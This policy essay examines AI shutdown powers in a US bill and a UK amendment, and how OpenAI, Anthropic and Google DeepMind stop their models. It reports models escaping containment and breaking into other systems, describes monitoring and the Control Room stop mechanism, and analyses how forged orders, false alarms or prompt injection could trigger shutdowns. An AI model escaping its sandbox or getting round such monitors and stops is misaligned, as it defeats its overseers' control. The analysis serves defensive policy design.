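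An earlier version of the model is an attractive backup because the company already has it and customers' software probably works with it. But it may share the current version's weaknesses. If an attacker has found a document that makes the current version refuse to work, the same document may make the earlier one refuse too.

As introduced, the bill does not expressly require companies to secure the shutdown capability against misuse. A company could meet every listed requirement with a switch that any employee could operate from home. CISA could address this in its rules, which would be due 90 days after the law takes effect, or in its voluntary shutdown standards, which would be due after 180 days. Companies might therefore have to build their switches up to three months before the standards were published.

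### Forged orders and manufactured incidents

The bill would also let the Secretary order a company to act after a "covered incident". The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order, so this is a single channel in the voting model. The company would have to notify its users as far as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

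A fine of that size would tempt a company that received a convincing forgery to obey first and check later. The Secretary would discover the fraud from the confirmation, but by then the service would have stopped. Requiring the company to call back first on a number it already holds would delay a shutdown by only minutes. DCC does this when a British energy supplier asks to change its command limits.

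An adversary could also try to create a covered incident. Some covered incidents require at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but a "loss-of-control scenario" requires no damage. It includes a model pursuing an unintended goal by acting against its operator's instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. A prompt injection in a document at one water company might meet this definition. The main protection is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate. The Secretary could suspend that company's account under this rule, but not shut down a model that millions of people use.

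Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The emergency power differs from his description because it would apply only after an incident has occurred, and the incident need not come close to a catastrophe.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company that used all its time could wait a week after the order for an answer. A week is probably quick enough for a chatbot, but far too slow for a hospital that relies on the model and has no backup. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

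Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued in the press release that customers will trust companies that can stop their systems, saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Customers may well want companies to have this ability, but they also want to know who else can stop the systems, as the F-35's buyers showed.

### Powers over British data centres

In the UK Parliament, Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which also covers companies that control large electrical loads. The amendment would allow regulations under which the Secretary of State could order the shutdown of an AI system or of the whole data centre that hosts it.

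The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order. The regulations would also have to provide secure channels for the order and regular exercises to check that a data centre could receive it safely and carry it out. H.R. 9917 requires neither. The exercises would probably be more useful than they appear, because they would show staff what a genuine order looks like and reveal which other services fail when the AI stops.

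The amendment provides no steps between leaving a system running and turning it off, and it does not expressly require anyone to keep dependent services going. These gaps matter most when a shutdown order covers an entire data centre, which may also host hospital records or a bank's payment system. An adversary who wanted to take down those services could try to provoke an AI emergency there.

Restarting would also be slow, because after a shutdown a data centre could not resume work until its operator had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. This rule is sensible when the danger was real, but if the shutdown order was forged or based on false evidence, the rule would prolong the damage unless officials could quickly declare the shutdown a mistake.

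The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate. If an operator seemed likely to disobey, the government could close the premises or turn off the systems itself, and the operator could then ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that operators would get as much notice as possible, but the amendment provides only for written notice of what the government has done, as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards.

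Eleven MPs from several parties supported Sobel, but according to Computer Weekly the government had not endorsed the idea. As of 3 June 2026, the House of Commons had not considered it. The bill later went to the House of Lords, where Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, proposed a different power. Her amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let the Secretary of State direct providers of essential services to remove, disable or modify a supplier's products if using them put national security at risk.

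This power works through the customers, so stopping a widely used product would require directing each of them, or a whole class of them, and allowing a reasonable time to comply. That is much too slow for an AI system that is spreading an attack. The power is also hard to abuse, because a forged direction would affect only the organisations that received it, and they would have time to check it. The secrecy provisions weaken this protection a little, because the Secretary of State could forbid an organisation to reveal that it had received a direction, and a forger could add the same prohibition to discourage the victim from asking others about it.

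### How OpenAI stops its own models

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and tightened its rules on monitoring and stopping research.

Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

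An incident on 20 September soon tested these arrangements. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have blocked access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours earlier.

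OpenAI has since described *Control Room*, a central system that connects all the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the steps in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job that should stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions.

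The stop therefore acts outside the model. It also works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into their program, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 points out in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from frontier research jobs until the service recovers. This prevents a model or a careless employee from escaping a stop by disabling the system that issues it. But it also means that an adversary who only wants to interrupt OpenAI's research doesn't need to forge an order, because disabling Control Room stops every frontier job at once. Ordinary faults would also stop these jobs, for almost nine hours a year if Control Room worked 99.9 per cent of the time (an invented figure).

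OpenAI can reasonably accept this default for research jobs, which can usually wait a few hours. The services it sells run on a separate, more centralised system with its own way of taking a model offline. If that system used the same default, one failure could cut off every customer.

OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero. This would hardly matter when people make the decision, because detection and checking can take an hour, and 35 seconds is about 1 per cent of that. Automatic stops save far more time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, so nobody can recognise a false alarm before the job stops.

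Slower decisions go through OpenAI's management. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The framework also commits OpenAI to halt development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level of danger until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this commitment is voluntary. An outside judge could review a stop under the American and British proposals, but none can review a stop by OpenAI or order one that management has refused.

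OpenAI has also restarted a model in stages. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it behaved in unexpected ways. It then added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. A staged restart is less disruptive than leaving a model off until every question has an answer, and developers learn more from it than from restoring full access at once.

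### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's as long as its safeguards held. That condition is a weaker commitment than a deadline, because someone first has to decide that the safeguards have stopped holding. Anthropic can stop its commercial models, as it did in June.

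Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should comply when Anthropic genuinely tells it to pause, even if it disagrees, but should be suspicious of unverified messages that claim to come from the company. It should also examine requests to unlock risky behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful. This usually makes sense, because a stranger who asks a model to be careful rarely does any harm. However, a forged order to stop is also a request to be more careful, and the experiments on web agents showed that such an order can prevent a lot of legitimate work.

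Under the constitution, Claude should also stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen it. This could make a stolen copy less useful, but an adversary might try to persuade a legitimate copy that it had been stolen. Whether that would work depends on how strong the evidence has to be.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025) covers the risk that a model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats losing the ability to shut down a model as a loss of control. Both provisions concern a model that fails to stop. A shutdown caused by an attacker would more naturally count as a cybersecurity incident, for which OpenAI has a separate response plan. The two kinds of incident can look the same at first. If a model goes offline after an alarm, the safety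 team may want to keep it off while the security team wants to know whether an intruder caused the alarm. The companies would benefit from rehearsing this case with both teams.

### What a false alarm is worth

A rule that stops the system when staff are in doubt makes false alarms more useful to an adversary. Under OpenAI's rule, an adversary can stop a job by keeping staff unsure for half an hour, without having to convince them that there is danger.

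Suppose that out of 100 false alarms, staff can disprove 60 in time, remain unsure about 35 and mistake 5 for real danger. The first rule stops a job only for the 5 mistakes, while OpenAI's rule also stops one for each of the 35 unsure cases, for a total of 40. Whatever the figures, OpenAI's rule never stops fewer jobs than the first. If staff can investigate ten alarms in half an hour and forty arrive together, OpenAI's rule will stop thirty jobs because nobody had time to investigate their alarms.

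The rule can still be right. Let C be the cost of an unnecessary pause and L the loss that a necessary one prevents. If p is the probability that an unresolved alarm is real, pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (L + C)

If a pause costs $1 million and a real escape would cost $1 billion, staff should pause whenever the chance of real danger is above about 0.1 per cent. An alarm that experts can't explain after half an hour probably meets that standard. But if the system runs a country's hospitals and a pause would cost $500 million, they should pause only if the chance is above one in three. So a default that suits a research laboratory could be a serious mistake in a law that also covers public services.

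A pause can disrupt much more than one job. After the alert of 20 September, which was genuine, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. A competitor or hostile government that could fake such an alert might delay that work by eleven days. An outsider would have trouble doing so, because OpenAI isolates its research from the internet and employees investigate the cause of an alert. A disloyal employee would have a better chance of faking one.

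Owners can reduce what an adversary gains from a false alarm without giving up the default. Saving a job's progress when it pauses lowers C, because the job can resume where it stopped. Staff can also check an alarm against evidence from a separate source, such as network records that the monitored job can't alter. Both measures also make the rule easier to keep in force, since frequent false stops tempt people to bypass it, as Ye warned. Staff under pressure to finish a training run may start to call an alarm "conclusively" false on weak evidence.

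Under the American bill, a shutdown continues if the Secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days. Someone who caused the shutdown with false evidence would benefit from every day of delay. Congress could instead make each emergency order expire after, say, three days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh evidence. A shutdown caused by a false alarm would then last three days at most, provided the fresh evidence exposed the error. But a dangerous system could restart because an official missed a deadline, so expiring orders are better suited to a service that many people depend on than to a model that has already broken into other companies' computers.
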